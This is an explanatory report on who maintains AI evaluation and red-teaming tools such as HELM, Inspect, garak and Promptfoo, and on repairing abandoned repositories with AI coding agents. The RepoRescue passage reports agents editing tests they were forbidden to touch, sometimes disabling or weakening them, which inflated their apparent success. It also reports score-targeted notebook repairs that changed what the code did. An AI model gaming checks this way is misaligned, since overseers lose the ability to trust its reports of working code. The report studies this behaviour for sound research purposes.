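4. **Keep an unproven method outside at first.** Use a small repository or a fork, and state that it is for one paper. Offer it to the shared library once a second group wants to use it, because its maintainers will have to support it after you have moved on.

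5. **If you start a new tool, test it against the old one.** As with a port, compare numbers: load the same SAE in both, pass in the same activations, and publish any differences between the features.

6. **Name who will maintain it in two years.** If you can't, contribute to the existing tool even if your own design is better.

Two maintainers who want to merge their libraries should choose which one to keep, and start by making it load everything saved with the other. They can then move over the tests and only the features that people use. The maintainer of the discontinued library should get commit and release rights in the one that stays. Otherwise, one small team will have to support the users of both libraries.

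## Housing evaluation software in an institution

An institution can hire a replacement when a maintainer leaves, so it should be able to maintain a tool for longer than one person can. Institutions house several evaluation harnesses. Every harness needs an engine, which sends prompts to a model and records the scores, and a collection of tests to run. HELM and lm-evaluation-harness contain both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separated them into Inspect (the engine) and Inspect Evals (the tests).

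| Project | Whose account holds the code | Who does the work | Latest change | What users can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford University | Volunteers | Active development ended in June 2026 | Repairs when volunteers have time |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | EleutherAI and many outsiders | Lighter installation in December 2025 | Regular releases, some with breaking changes |
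| Inspect | UK government | AISI and Meridian Labs | Its creator founded Meridian Labs | Several releases a month |
| Inspect Evals | UK government | Generality Labs | Pull requests by approval only, by September 2026 | Upkeep of existing tests and a register of new ones |

### HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM in 2022 as a "living" benchmark that it would keep updating. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the first round tested 30 language models from 12 organizations on 42 scenarios, HELM's word for tests. CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists ten papers that used the framework, including some on images, audio and medicine.

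HELM looked healthy until shortly before active development ended. Stanford CRFM (2025) published an Arabic leaderboard on 18 December, and Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) came out on 30 April. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June. Anyone estimating its lifespan in May from its recent activity would have had no warning.

Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain HELM on a "best-effort basis". The code and leaderboards stay online, but nobody will add features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards. The maintainers have no release schedule and no longer have time for research collaborations.

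HELM's maintainers still welcome fixes for significant bugs, repairs after a company changes its API, and additions of notable models and scenarios. A model or scenario counts as notable if it is widely used, has been published in a peer-reviewed venue, or is of significant interest to a particular community. The maintainers refuse new features, minor variants of existing models and "homebrew" scenarios. Contributors have to open an issue and wait for a reply before sending a pull request, and the maintainers close any pull request without a linked issue. A researcher could therefore get a published safety test into HELM's code, but its scores are unlikely to appear on the official leaderboards.

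Stanford CRFM expects the core software to work for a long time. It is less confident about the scenarios and models because many rely on outside APIs that may change, and companies may withdraw the models. Users should test the parts they need before relying on them.

Dependencies will also cause trouble. HELM 0.5.16 needs a 3.x version of Hugging Face's datasets library, 3.1 or later, while the November 2026 release of Inspect Evals needs version 4.8.5 or later. Anyone comparing results from the two already has to install them in separate environments. It isn't clear whether HELM's volunteers would consider this conflict a significant bug.

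The policy is still one of the better ways to retire a research tool. It lists alternatives, which few deprecation notices do, and it allows forks. People planning a public fork should talk to the maintainers first and must not claim Stanford's endorsement. The main uncertainty is how much time the volunteers have, which depends heavily on whether they include the developer whose account made about two-thirds of HELM's commits in the year to May 2025.

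The only reason the policy gives for the change is the maintainers' lack of time, but funding may have played a part. According to 4o4-ai's *HELM Long Context*, Stanford produced one leaderboard with LVMH, the luxury goods company, and an industrial affiliate program at the university paid for it. Sponsors are less likely to pay for repairs to an old leaderboard than for a new one, because they can easily see what they get from a new one.

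### lm-evaluation-harness

EleutherAI began its harness in August 2020, two years before HELM, and was still releasing new versions in 2026. The project's main contributors changed during that time, and the developer with the most commits overall had almost stopped contributing by 2025.

The record for version 0.4.12, from May 2026, lists Lintang Sutawika, Hailey Schoelkopf, Leo Gao and Baber Abbasi first. Abbasi published that release and wrote ten of its 59 pull requests, so he seems to be the main maintainer now. Sutawika is affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University, while Stella Biderman lists EleutherAI and Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm. Because the contributors have so many different employers, the harness could probably still be maintained if any one source of salaries ended.

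Sutawika and colleagues also list 26 first-time contributors in that release. One of them wrote 13 of the pull requests, more than Abbasi did. This is a healthy sign, but somebody still has to review all that work, and a list of authors doesn't show how many people review it.

The rewrite that produced version 0.4.0 probably made it easier for outsiders to contribute. It let them define a test in a configuration file that specifies the dataset, the prompt and how to extract an answer. They can add many tests this way without changing the engine, or keep a test in their own files and load it from there. EleutherAI asks anyone proposing a new test to run it on a publicly available model and compare the result with published scores.

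In December 2025 the developers removed PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library from the basic installation, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). A user who wants to run Hugging Face models now installs `lm_eval[hf]`, and one who only calls commercial models installs `lm_eval[api]`. Users who only call commercial models no longer have to install several large packages they never use, and a fault in one of those packages can't stop them from working. Old setup scripts that install plain `lm_eval` and then load a Hugging Face model have to be changed.

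Users should expect more changes like this. Version 0.4.12 renamed one class, raised the minimum version of a dependency and banned a combination of settings that had failed without an error message. The package's listing still labels it alpha software after almost six years. EleutherAI has maintained the harness for longer than Stanford developed HELM, but has never promised that old scripts will work with new releases.

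### Inspect

According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. AISI released it as open source in May 2024. That November, *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) described him as a staff engineer at AISI who led Inspect's development.

He has since founded Meridian Labs, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as a nonprofit that hosts Inspect and other evaluation tools. UK AISI's *Inspect* credits both AISI and Meridian Labs with developing the framework, so Inspect's creator appears to have left the institute but stayed with the project. The package still names AISI as its author, and the code remains in a UK government account, so users did not have to move to a new repository.

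The division of labor is clearer for the add-ons than for the engine. In its list of extensions, UK AISI credits itself with several sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an AI agent can run code safely. It credits Meridian Labs with one sandbox and the tools for analyzing transcripts and plotting results. If the two organizations disagreed about the engine, Inspect's MIT license would let either continue developing it alone, but users would then have to choose between two versions.

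Other organizations have reasons to help maintain Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, retired its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, another evaluator, built its cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports both cases and a total of more than 240 contributors. One contributor planned two months of grant-funded work and stayed for seven. That person had 56 pull requests merged across Inspect's repositories, half of them in the engine, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*.

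Inspect changes quickly. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten releases in August 2026, and by the end of October the version number had reached 0.3.287. This speed is useful when a company releases a new model. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October fix for Claude models that Inspect did not recognize and that failed when an agent's tools changed. But almost every release since April 2024 has raised only the last part of the version number, so users can't tell from it which updates are likely to affect their results. A study that lasts several months should use the same exact version throughout.

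### Inspect Evals and its contribution rule

Inspect Evals has a similar name to Inspect and a government address, but a different team runs it. Jay, its head of technology and standards, explained this in a forum comment and called the arrangement "pretty confusing". From January 2025, AISI paid Arcadia Impact, a London organization, to maintain the collection.

AISI and its US counterpart both used the tests, but the number of staff AISI funded still fell. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. It got 1.2, partly because value-added tax now had to come out of the contract. In *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia warned that bug fixes and reviews would slow down and asked donors for $50,000 to cover the next three months, which they provided. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, has since taken over the maintenance, probably because of a restructure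 that Jay mentioned in a comment.

The maintainers then reduced what they accept from outsiders in two stages. On 8 May 2026 they stopped taking code for new tests. The collection had grown from a few examples to more than 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that one package could no longer hold them all. Pinning every dependency to one version would keep results stable, but different tests would then need conflicting versions. Thorough checks made the tests more reliable but discouraged contributors.

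After that date, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited bug fixes and updates to existing tests. By 25 September, when UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out, the maintainers were accepting pull requests only from people they had already approved. The announcement gives no reason. The pressures behind the May decision may also explain this one, since reviewing changes to more than 120 tests takes a lot of time. Generative AI may also have contributed. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) notes that with generative AI, pull requests take much less work to write but no less to review. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2026) reports that some projects now refuse all outside contributions.

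Users who find a fault can still open an issue and upload the log files that show it, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). This seems sensible because the maintainers already use coding agents, which can draft many fixes, but only somebody who has run the test and seen it fail can supply the log. However, a user with an urgent and correct fix may have to keep it in a private copy until the maintainers act.

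New tests now stay in their authors' repositories. The author submits a short file to a public register, giving the repository's address and the exact commit to use. Automated checks confirm that the commit exists. Claude then checks that the code looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. None of the checks Inspect Evals lists for the register compares the test's scores with published results.

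The register solves the dependency problem, because users install each test separately and an update to one can't break another. It also returns much of the maintenance to the researchers who wrote the tests. Arcadia had presented Inspect Evals as a way to avoid relying on unmaintained research code in scattered repositories. For new tests, users depend on such repositories again, although they are easier to find and have passed some basic checks. If an author graduates and deletes the repository, the register's link to it will break.

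### Why the tests cost more than the engine

A repair to one test helps only the people who use that test, unlike a repair to the engine, which benefits every test that runs on it. Each test has its own dataset, prompt and scoring rule, and many also have tools or containers. Maintaining a large collection therefore means looking after a hundred or more small research projects by different authors.

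When Arcadia requested funding, it had more than 90 evaluations and the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Assuming 220 working days a year, that is less than three days per evaluation each year, and the same people also had to review contributions and answer users.

Maintaining evaluation software involves correcting individual tests, and the release notes for lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.12 list a dozen such corrections. In RACE, a reading comprehension exam, the harness had been leaving out the body of the question. In MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, it had placed the answers to worked examples in the user's part of the conversation. A maintainer would have to read the actual prompts or notice an odd score to find either fault.

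Dependencies add to the work. One test in Inspect Evals needs a package that its maintainers install only on Python 3.12 or earlier, so people with newer versions can't run it. The recommended disk space for the whole collection is 100 gigabytes, mostly for datasets and containers. Arcadia reported that some evaluations stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. It warned that such changes can also change how a test behaves without anyone noticing.

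Checking a repaired test is often harder than writing the repair. Alexandra Abbas, Celia Waggoner and Justin Olive describe their first eight months of this work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The team runs a leading model on part of each test and investigates any difference of more than 5% from the published score. Such differences are fairly common, because papers often leave out settings such as the sampling temperature. Some of the original code is also faulty, so matching the published score doesn't prove that a test is right. The team also reads transcripts to check that the model failed because a task was hard and not because a tool was broken. They have to repeat much of this by hand when the test's code changes.

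Contributors run the whole dataset when they can afford to. Otherwise they use a random sample that costs no more than $100 or covers 10–20% of the questions. Small samples make the comparison unreliable. If a model's true score is 70% and the sample has 100 questions, the standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

If the 5% limit means five percentage points, a correct test would fall outside it more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points and false alarms almost disappear. But at $100 each, running 120 evaluations on a single model costs $12,000, and a change to a shared dependency could be a reason to check all of them.

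Models also give different answers to the same question, so a reliable score may need several runs. Abbas and colleagues choose the number of runs, K, so that:

E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here E[σ²] is the average variance between repeated scores on the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the average scores of different questions. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, further runs add little. The team estimates both quantities by running 100 questions ten times each, so it needs 1,000 answers before the main measurement begins.

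Engines also take a lot of work to maintain, as Inspect's ten releases in one month suggest, and none of these projects has published how many hours it spends on each part. But Stanford and the Inspect Evals team separately reached similar conclusions. Stanford expects HELM's core to last longer than its scenarios, and Generality Labs has stopped adding tests to its package while AISI and Meridian Labs continue to develop the engine.

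### Questions to ask a host

According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research expected to wait longer for new features if it adopted Inspect, because an outside team might have other priorities. It also expected to spend weeks moving its existing tests. It decided that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks. Anyone considering adopting a harness can ask its host about both feature delays and migration time.

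1. Who can publish a release, and who employs them? JJ Allaire's account on PyPI lists both Inspect and Inspect Evals among its 15 projects, although he no longer seems to work for the institute named as their author. Check that the host could publish a fix without him.

2. When does the current funding end? A well-known name is little help here, since a government institute funded Inspect Evals in contracts as short as three months. If volunteers do the work, ask roughly how many hours a week they have.

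3. What will the host do if it can no longer maintain the harness? Ask for a written policy while the project is still active. HELM's is a good model, because users can see which repairs the volunteers will accept and which alternatives to consider.

4. When did somebody last check the test you need? Ask which model they used, how many questions they ran and which published score they compared it with. An excellent engine can run a faulty test, so the harness's reputation doesn't answer this.

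5. How will you find out that a test has changed? Inspect Evals asks contributors to raise a test's version number whenever a change could affect its results. Record that number beside every score, along with the exact version of the engine. If the host doesn't number its tests, record the commit.

6. Will the maintainers accept a fix from you? Send a small one before you depend on the harness, or ask for approval in advance where the rules require it. If the answer is no, allow time for keeping a private copy.

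7. How long would it take to leave? Time a trial move of one important test to another harness. Keep your own datasets and scoring functions in separate files, so that only the code connecting them to the engine has to change. An organization that uses the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release should keep that second version working, because it may have only a few days to replace the first.

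## Moving an academic tool into a company or a foundation

An academic whose tool has no institution behind it can try to move it into one. There are four common ways to do this.

| Route | What the new host gets | What the author needs to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires the author | The author's working time | Whether the job includes maintaining the tool |
| A company adopts the repository | Control over changes to the code | Who keeps access if the author leaves |
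| A company buys the business built around the tool | Staff, customers, the name and rights in the code | Whether promises about the free version are binding |
| The owner donates the project to a foundation | The name, the accounts and a role in governance | Who will do the maintenance |

Hiring the tool's author without transferring the code is the least secure route, because a manager can give the author other work while the code stays in a personal account that nobody else controls. It is also the easiest to reverse, since an author who leaves takes the project with them. Many projects combine several routes.

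### garak

garak is a program that scans language models for weaknesses. As Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues explain in *garak* (2024), a "generator" connects it to a model, a "probe" sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a "detector" decides whether each reply counts as a failure. Many published attacks exist only as research code that needs a lot of modification before it will run on other models. Someone who rewrites such an attack as a garak probe gives it a maintained home, so garak also preserves work from repositories that nobody looks after.

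Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen began garak during a sabbatical. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository dates from 10 May 2023 and started under his personal account. He first released garak under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. By June 2024 he had switched to the Apache license, which lets a company put the code into a closed product. The switch probably made garak easier for a company to adopt.

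The June 2024 paper lists Derczynski and two of his four co-authors at NVIDIA, so the company had hired him by then. DEF CON's *Garak*, the entry for a demonstration at the hacker conference that August, still linked to his personal account. In September, IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models* reported that he was maintaining garak with a team at NVIDIA. The repository moved to NVIDIA's account in November, so the company's staff had worked for about five months or more on a project the company did not control.

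The move had little immediate effect on how often new versions came out. piwheels' *garak* page lists 12 releases in the year to the end of October 2024 and four in the next four months or so, about one a month in both periods. Two years later the project was still active. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) dates version 0.17.1 to 16 October 2026, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page offered version 0.18.0 by early December. NVIDIA counted nearly 120 probes in August 2024, and garak now has more than 190.

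NVIDIA took on a tool that already had regular releases, a community and an author who worked at NVIDIA. Nothing here suggests that the company would have done the same for a repository that had been inactive for a year.

Garak also still depended heavily on one person after the move. Ecosyste.ms figures from around May 2025 attribute about 74% of its 1,287 commits to a single committer, presumably Derczynski. NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski* profile describes him as heading the project with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for restricting what chatbots can say. The 74% covers the project's whole history, including the months when he worked mostly alone, so it may overstate the recent dependence. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* page now shows 99 contributors. If Derczynski left, NVIDIA could assign an engineer to replace him, which a university department could rarely do.

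Some parts of a transfer take longer than others. Just after the move, NVIDIA's README had instructions for pointing older copies of the code to the new address, but it still listed Derczynski's own email address for questions. The current README lists a company address. Its copyright line still names Derczynski, although that doesn't settle who owns the code NVIDIA's employees have written since.

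### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. It began at IBM, so its history is evidence about foundation hosting but not about rescuing academic software. IBM released ART in 2018 and donated it in June 2020 to a branch of the Linux Foundation now called LF AI & Data. That September, LF AI (2020) announced that the legal transfer of ART and two other IBM toolkits was complete and that they had new GitHub locations, and it promised "vendor-neutral and open governance".

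New projects at the foundation start in incubation. To graduate, ART had to show wide adoption, contributions from several organizations and documented governance, according to LF AI & Data. Owotogbe and colleagues date the graduation to February 2022, but the statistics in the foundation's own announcement refer to December 2021. Most likely, the foundation approved the graduation in December and announced it in February.

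Donating ART to the foundation changed who controlled the project much more than who did the work. The foundation's announcement lists the services ART received as program management, event coordination, legal help and marketing, and does not mention engineers. The project's leader still worked at IBM when ART graduated, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, written after the donation, says IBM's team leads development.

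Contributions have fallen a long way since graduation. Adding up the pull requests that Owotogbe and colleagues list by the year of their creation gives these totals:

| Year | Pull requests to ART |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 115 |
| 2020 | 323 |
| 2021 | 340 |
| 2022 | 296 |
| 2023 | 224 |
| 2024 | 108 |

They list none for 2025, but they seem to have left out any year with fewer than ten. ART still had a commit in the second half of 2025, so it counts among the five active robustness tools. Cankurt's page *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, updated in March 2026, gives July 2025 as the date of the latest release.

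Nobody can tell from one project whether ART would have declined sooner without the foundation. Research interest has shifted from image classifiers toward language models, which would have reduced contributions under any host. The increase after June 2020 is also hard to credit to the foundation, because IBM's staff may have written much of that code. But the foundation does protect ART if IBM stops working on it, because another company could take over the lead without negotiating with IBM for the repository.

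A foundation offers very little protection to a tool with one tired maintainer. It can hold the name and the accounts, but someone still has to update the tool when PyTorch changes. A project also needs contributions from several organizations to graduate, so a foundation suits projects that have already attracted other developers.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, did not originate in academia. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* traces it to Ian Webster's work at the chat company Discord, where he led the language-model engineering team. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool in 2024, and the company grew to 23 people.

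OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed. The sale still had to meet closing conditions when The Next Web's headline described Promptfoo as already part of OpenAI. By 9 November, Agent Security Index listed the company as part of OpenAI.

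OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, and said it would also continue building the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo also promised that the software would stay open source, that the team would keep maintaining it for "any AI model or application", and that it would continue to support a range of model providers. Neither announcement says how many people will work on the free version or for how long.

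The first two promises still held eight months later. According to Agent Security Index, Promptfoo still had the MIT license, and its latest release was from 25 October and its latest commit from the day of the check. The free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month, according to the same listing. Anyone may modify and run MIT-licensed code, so the limit presumably applies to a service on Promptfoo's servers, and it may predate the sale. Users should find out which features need that service, because the license doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep running it.

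Eight months is too short to judge the purchase. The harder test will come when the free version and Frontier compete for the same engineers. More authors and users will face this question, since Agent Security Index also lists purchases of three other companies that test AI systems, two announced and one not yet closed at the time of its check:

| Company | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 |
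| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026, not yet closed |

### Whether companies keep tools alive

Owotogbe and colleagues write that industry-backed robustness tools more often show recent activity than academic ones. In January 2026, two of the seven industry tools on their list of 28 were active (ART and LLMart), compared with three of the 20 university tools. The remaining tool, which came from an individual, was inactive.

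The text of their paper gives a different split from the list, with five tools (17.85%) from industry and 22 (78.57%) from academia. It also describes AdvBox as academic, although the list classes it as industry, which explains one of the two missing tools.

| Way of counting | Industry tools active | Academic tools active |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Using the shares in the text | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
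| Listed tools begun before 2024 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |

The second row shows the result if both reclassified tools were inactive. The third row excludes young tools, which have had little time to become inactive, and industry's advantage nearly disappears.

Even the difference in the first row could easily be luck. If a tool's origin made no difference, at least two of the five active tools would be among the seven from industry about 39% of the time. LLMart had only 22 commits and four contributors, and if it had become inactive, the two groups would have had almost equal shares of active tools.

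The median time from the year of a tool's first commit to the year of its last is four years for industry tools and two for academic tools. But ART is the only one of the seven industry tools that passed four years, while five academic tools, some of them now inactive, reached at least six.

Several industry tools lapsed despite having many users. AdverTorch and AdvBox each collected more than 1,300 GitHub stars, and both were active from 2018 to 2022. PromptBench, which tests language models, gained 1,386 stars in 2023, its first year. Its last commit was in 2024 and its owner has archived it, but users gave it another 319 stars in 2025. Google's Lucid had lapsed earlier, when its developers moved to other subjects.

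The study sorts tools by where they began, so it doesn't measure what happens when a company adopts an academic tool. Measuring that would require comparing adopted tools with similar ones that stayed in universities, while allowing for the fact that companies choose healthy projects, as NVIDIA did. For now, there is little evidence that a company will keep maintaining a tool it adopts, so an author should ask about the particular team and budget.

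### What a new owner can change

A company's priorities are the most likely thing to change. A company maintains a free tool because it helps sell something, attracts staff or meets an internal need, and a reorganization can remove any of these reasons. NVIDIA packages garak for use with its NeMo Evaluator, which gives the company a practical reason to keep garak working. That reason would weaken if NVIDIA replaced the evaluator.

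A company can also narrow a tool's scope without abandoning it. The risks OpenAI listed for Frontier's customers include prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads), data leaks and misuse of tools. A researcher studying whether a model deceives its developers may need tests that no paying customer has requested. Garak's scope has so far widened instead. It now tests whole applications and agents as well as bare models, and its examples still include GPT-2.

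License changes are less common but harder to undo. Renaud Deraison started Nessus, a scanner for computer networks, as free software in 1998, and it became proprietary with version 3 in October 2005. The earlier code kept its old license, so developers could fork it as OpenVAS, which had a new release as recently as November 2026. An open license therefore protects the versions already published, but keeping a fork up to date takes the people and money that the original author lacked.

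The conflict of interest is particularly serious for safety tools, because the new owner may sell the systems that the tool tests. OpenAI owns both Promptfoo and some of the models that Promptfoo's users test. Garak can test NVIDIA's hosted models and NeMo Guardrails, and the NeMo Guardrails team works on garak. There is no evidence that either company has weakened a test to help its own products, but an owner could do so in ways that are hard to notice, such as delaying adding a new attack until its own model resists it or switching off an embarrassing test by default.

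Ordinary changes to defaults already affect results. In December 2024, garak ran every probe by default and requested ten replies to each prompt. It now runs only the probes marked as active and requests five replies. Both changes save time and money, and neither looks self-serving, but default scans from the two periods aren't directly comparable. Derczynski and colleagues also point out that grouping the same results into different risk categories changes the headline scores, so the way a report groups its results can favor one product.

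Companies already recognize this conflict of interest when it involves people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how outside organizations will examine the company's models and includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Users of a company-owned scanner can check whether it favors its owner's model by running a few of its attacks on that model and a rival's through an independent harness such as Inspect, then grading the replies by hand.

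### Terms to ask for

An author has the most influence before signing an employment contract or transferring the repository. A lawyer should check the wording, and if a university owns the copyright, it has to agree to the transfer.

1. **A public starting point.** Before anything changes hands, tag the current version and deposit it on Zenodo with its full history. If the arrangement fails, anyone can start a fork from there.

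2. **Time for maintenance.** Ask for a stated share of the working week, such as one day, and for a second employee who can publish releases. "We support open source" is too vague to rely on when a product deadline arrives.

3. **The license.** Ask the company to keep future releases under the present license, and make sure this covers the test prompts and detectors as well as the engine. Be careful about assigning the copyright, because a company that owns all of it can change the terms of later versions alone. If it insists on ownership, make the open license a condition of the assignment.

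4. **Access after leaving.** The author should remain a maintainer as an individual, whoever employs them next. Check that the employment contract doesn't forbid this or claim ownership of work done in the author's own time.

5. **A way to get the project back.** Agree that if the company publishes no release for 12 months, it will transfer the name, repository, package and web address to the author or a named foundation. Ask for six months' notice of a planned closure too. Without the name and the package, a revived project has to find all its users again.

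6. **Equal treatment of models.** The tool should run the same default tests on the owner's products as on everyone else's and continue to support competitors. Ask for a public record of every change that could affect scores, with an outside reviewer for changes that favor the owner.

7. **Engineers as well as a foundation.** When a company donates a tool, ask it to commit named staff for at least two years. Ask the foundation who would choose a new leader if those people left.

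Few academics will get all seven. The license and the return of the project matter most, because they still help after the company has lost interest. A company that intends to keep its promises gives up almost nothing by agreeing to these two, so it is useful to find out before the transfer whether it will refuse.

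## Repairing old repositories with AI coding agents

Many abandoned tools will never have a new maintainer or an institution to adopt them, but an AI coding agent may be able to get them running again. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The agent also determines when to stop, and it sometimes stops before the job is done.

### The repair loop

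*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old code that had stopped working as Python, Java and other packages changed. Its five-step method also suits someone repairing a single repository.

1. **Rebuild the old environment.** Use the project's lockfile, or the package versions that existed on the date of the last commit, with a version of Python from the same period.
2. **Run the original tests there.** If they fail, fix the environment first. Otherwise nobody can tell later which faults are new.
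3. **Move to a current environment.** Run the same tests, record what fails, and rebuild once to check that the failures repeat.
4. **Let the agent fix the source.** It runs the tests, reads the code of the installed packages to find out what changed, and edits the project. It may not edit the tests, change the list of dependencies or install packages.
5. **Check the behavior.** Run the original test command again. Lin and colleagues required no failures and a count of passing tests within 5% of the original, so an agent could not succeed by dropping many tests. Then use the tool for a real task.

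The second step rules out a lot of old software. Of 94 unmaintained Python projects that looked suitable, only 47 passed their tests in the old environment and failed in the new one. The researchers added 122 Java repositories and 146 snapshots of active projects, each taken just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem. Research code often has no tests, so someone has to write a few while the old environment is running.

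*RELAY* (2026) describes an alternative that restores the build without changing the source code. It tries reusable repair rules first and sends the remaining cases to agents. This works better for the frozen code behind a paper, because readers need the original source.

### How often the repairs work

RepoRescue tested five systems on the Python repositories. Four used Anthropic's Claude Code with different models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5), and the fifth used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. The five systems restored between 36.8% and 51.8% of the test suites. But all four Claude Code systems sometimes edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. When the researchers removed those edits and ran the tests again, the four systems' success rates fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%, while Codex's was 49.7%.

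For two of the systems, the researchers also repeated the experiment with test edits blocked.

| System | All edits kept | Test edits removed afterwards | Test edits blocked during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not tried |
| Claude Code with GLM-5 | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Claude Code with Kimi K2.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

Kimi could often repair the source but took the easier route of editing the tests when it could. It is therefore worth making the test files read-only instead of just telling the agent not to edit them. About 90% of the forbidden edits were plausible updates to outdated tests, and the rest disabled or weakened a test. A maintainer may want to accept some of the updates, but should do so one at a time.

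The rule-based tool pyupgrade restored 14.5% of the Python suites. Such a tool is worth running first because it takes little compute and its changes are predictable. On Java, the best agent restored 83.6% of the suites, though the researchers had already updated the build settings. In six Java repositories, an agent's changes to the tests broke a repair that otherwise worked.

The hardest repairs needed matching changes across a whole codebase. Codex passed all 14 repositories that Lin and colleagues put in this group, and no other system passed more than two. However, the researchers judged difficulty from successful repairs, so the group leaves out similar repositories that every system failed to repair.

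Passing the tests did not guarantee a usable library. The researchers looked more closely at 34 repaired Python libraries that had been unmaintained. In five, the patch had not really addressed the problem, and seven failed when used for their intended purpose. The other 22 worked in realistic use, but the repair had introduced new faults in five of them. Twelve of the 34 passed every check. In one failure, the 29 tests for PyCG, which maps the function calls in a program, missed a crash that occurred when another tool called it.

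### Newer models and larger jobs

All five models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the current success rate is probably higher. But the reported figures may be inflated, because the models could have seen the maintainers' own fixes for the 146 snapshots during training.

Somewhat newer models still failed about half the time on a related task. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He et al., 2026) collected 203 dependency upgrades that had required a person to change the source code. Agents had an hour for each, and the researchers checked the results with tests the agents could not see. The best combination of model and program, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 upgrades. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 88 in the same program. The choice of program also mattered, as GPT-5.5 completed only 70 in Claude Code.

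The agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. Luo and colleagues instructed them to read the migration guide, search the whole repository and test their changes, which raised the best result by 15%, to about 115 of the 203 tasks. Only ten of the tasks were in Python, so the exact success rate may not apply to safety tools written in Python.

Supervised agents can do much larger jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and few interpretability libraries are nearly that large. But Sumner created Bun, so the project had someone who knew how it should behave, which an abandoned library usually lacks.

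### Repairing the code behind a paper

If a paper's code has no tests, the published result may be the only check on a repair. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, show that repairs can go wrong when an agent aims for that result. They reran 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions and scores the entries, and only 26% still gave roughly their original score.

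Installing packages from the time of each notebook lowered the share of notebooks that reproduced to 12%. The researchers had to guess the old environments from dates, because Kaggle no longer offered container images more than two years old.

They then built a system that edits a notebook to run in a current environment. It repairs errors, shortens runs that take too long and, if the score still differs from the original, changes the code to reduce the difference. It made up to 16 attempts per notebook, at an average cost of $0.65. Two people then compared a sample of the repaired notebooks with the originals to see whether they still did the same thing.

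| Model | Failing notebooks that reached their score | Share of those that still did the same thing | Implied rate of sound repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.1% | 71.5% | About 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 44.9% | 52.7% | About 24% |

GPT-OSS-120b reached more of the scores but probably produced fewer sound repairs. Nearly half of the mismatches came from the step that adjusts the score, which may change a model or its settings. The target was also loose. For example, Jin and colleagues counted a repaired notebook that scored 0.938 as a success, though the original scored 0.875.

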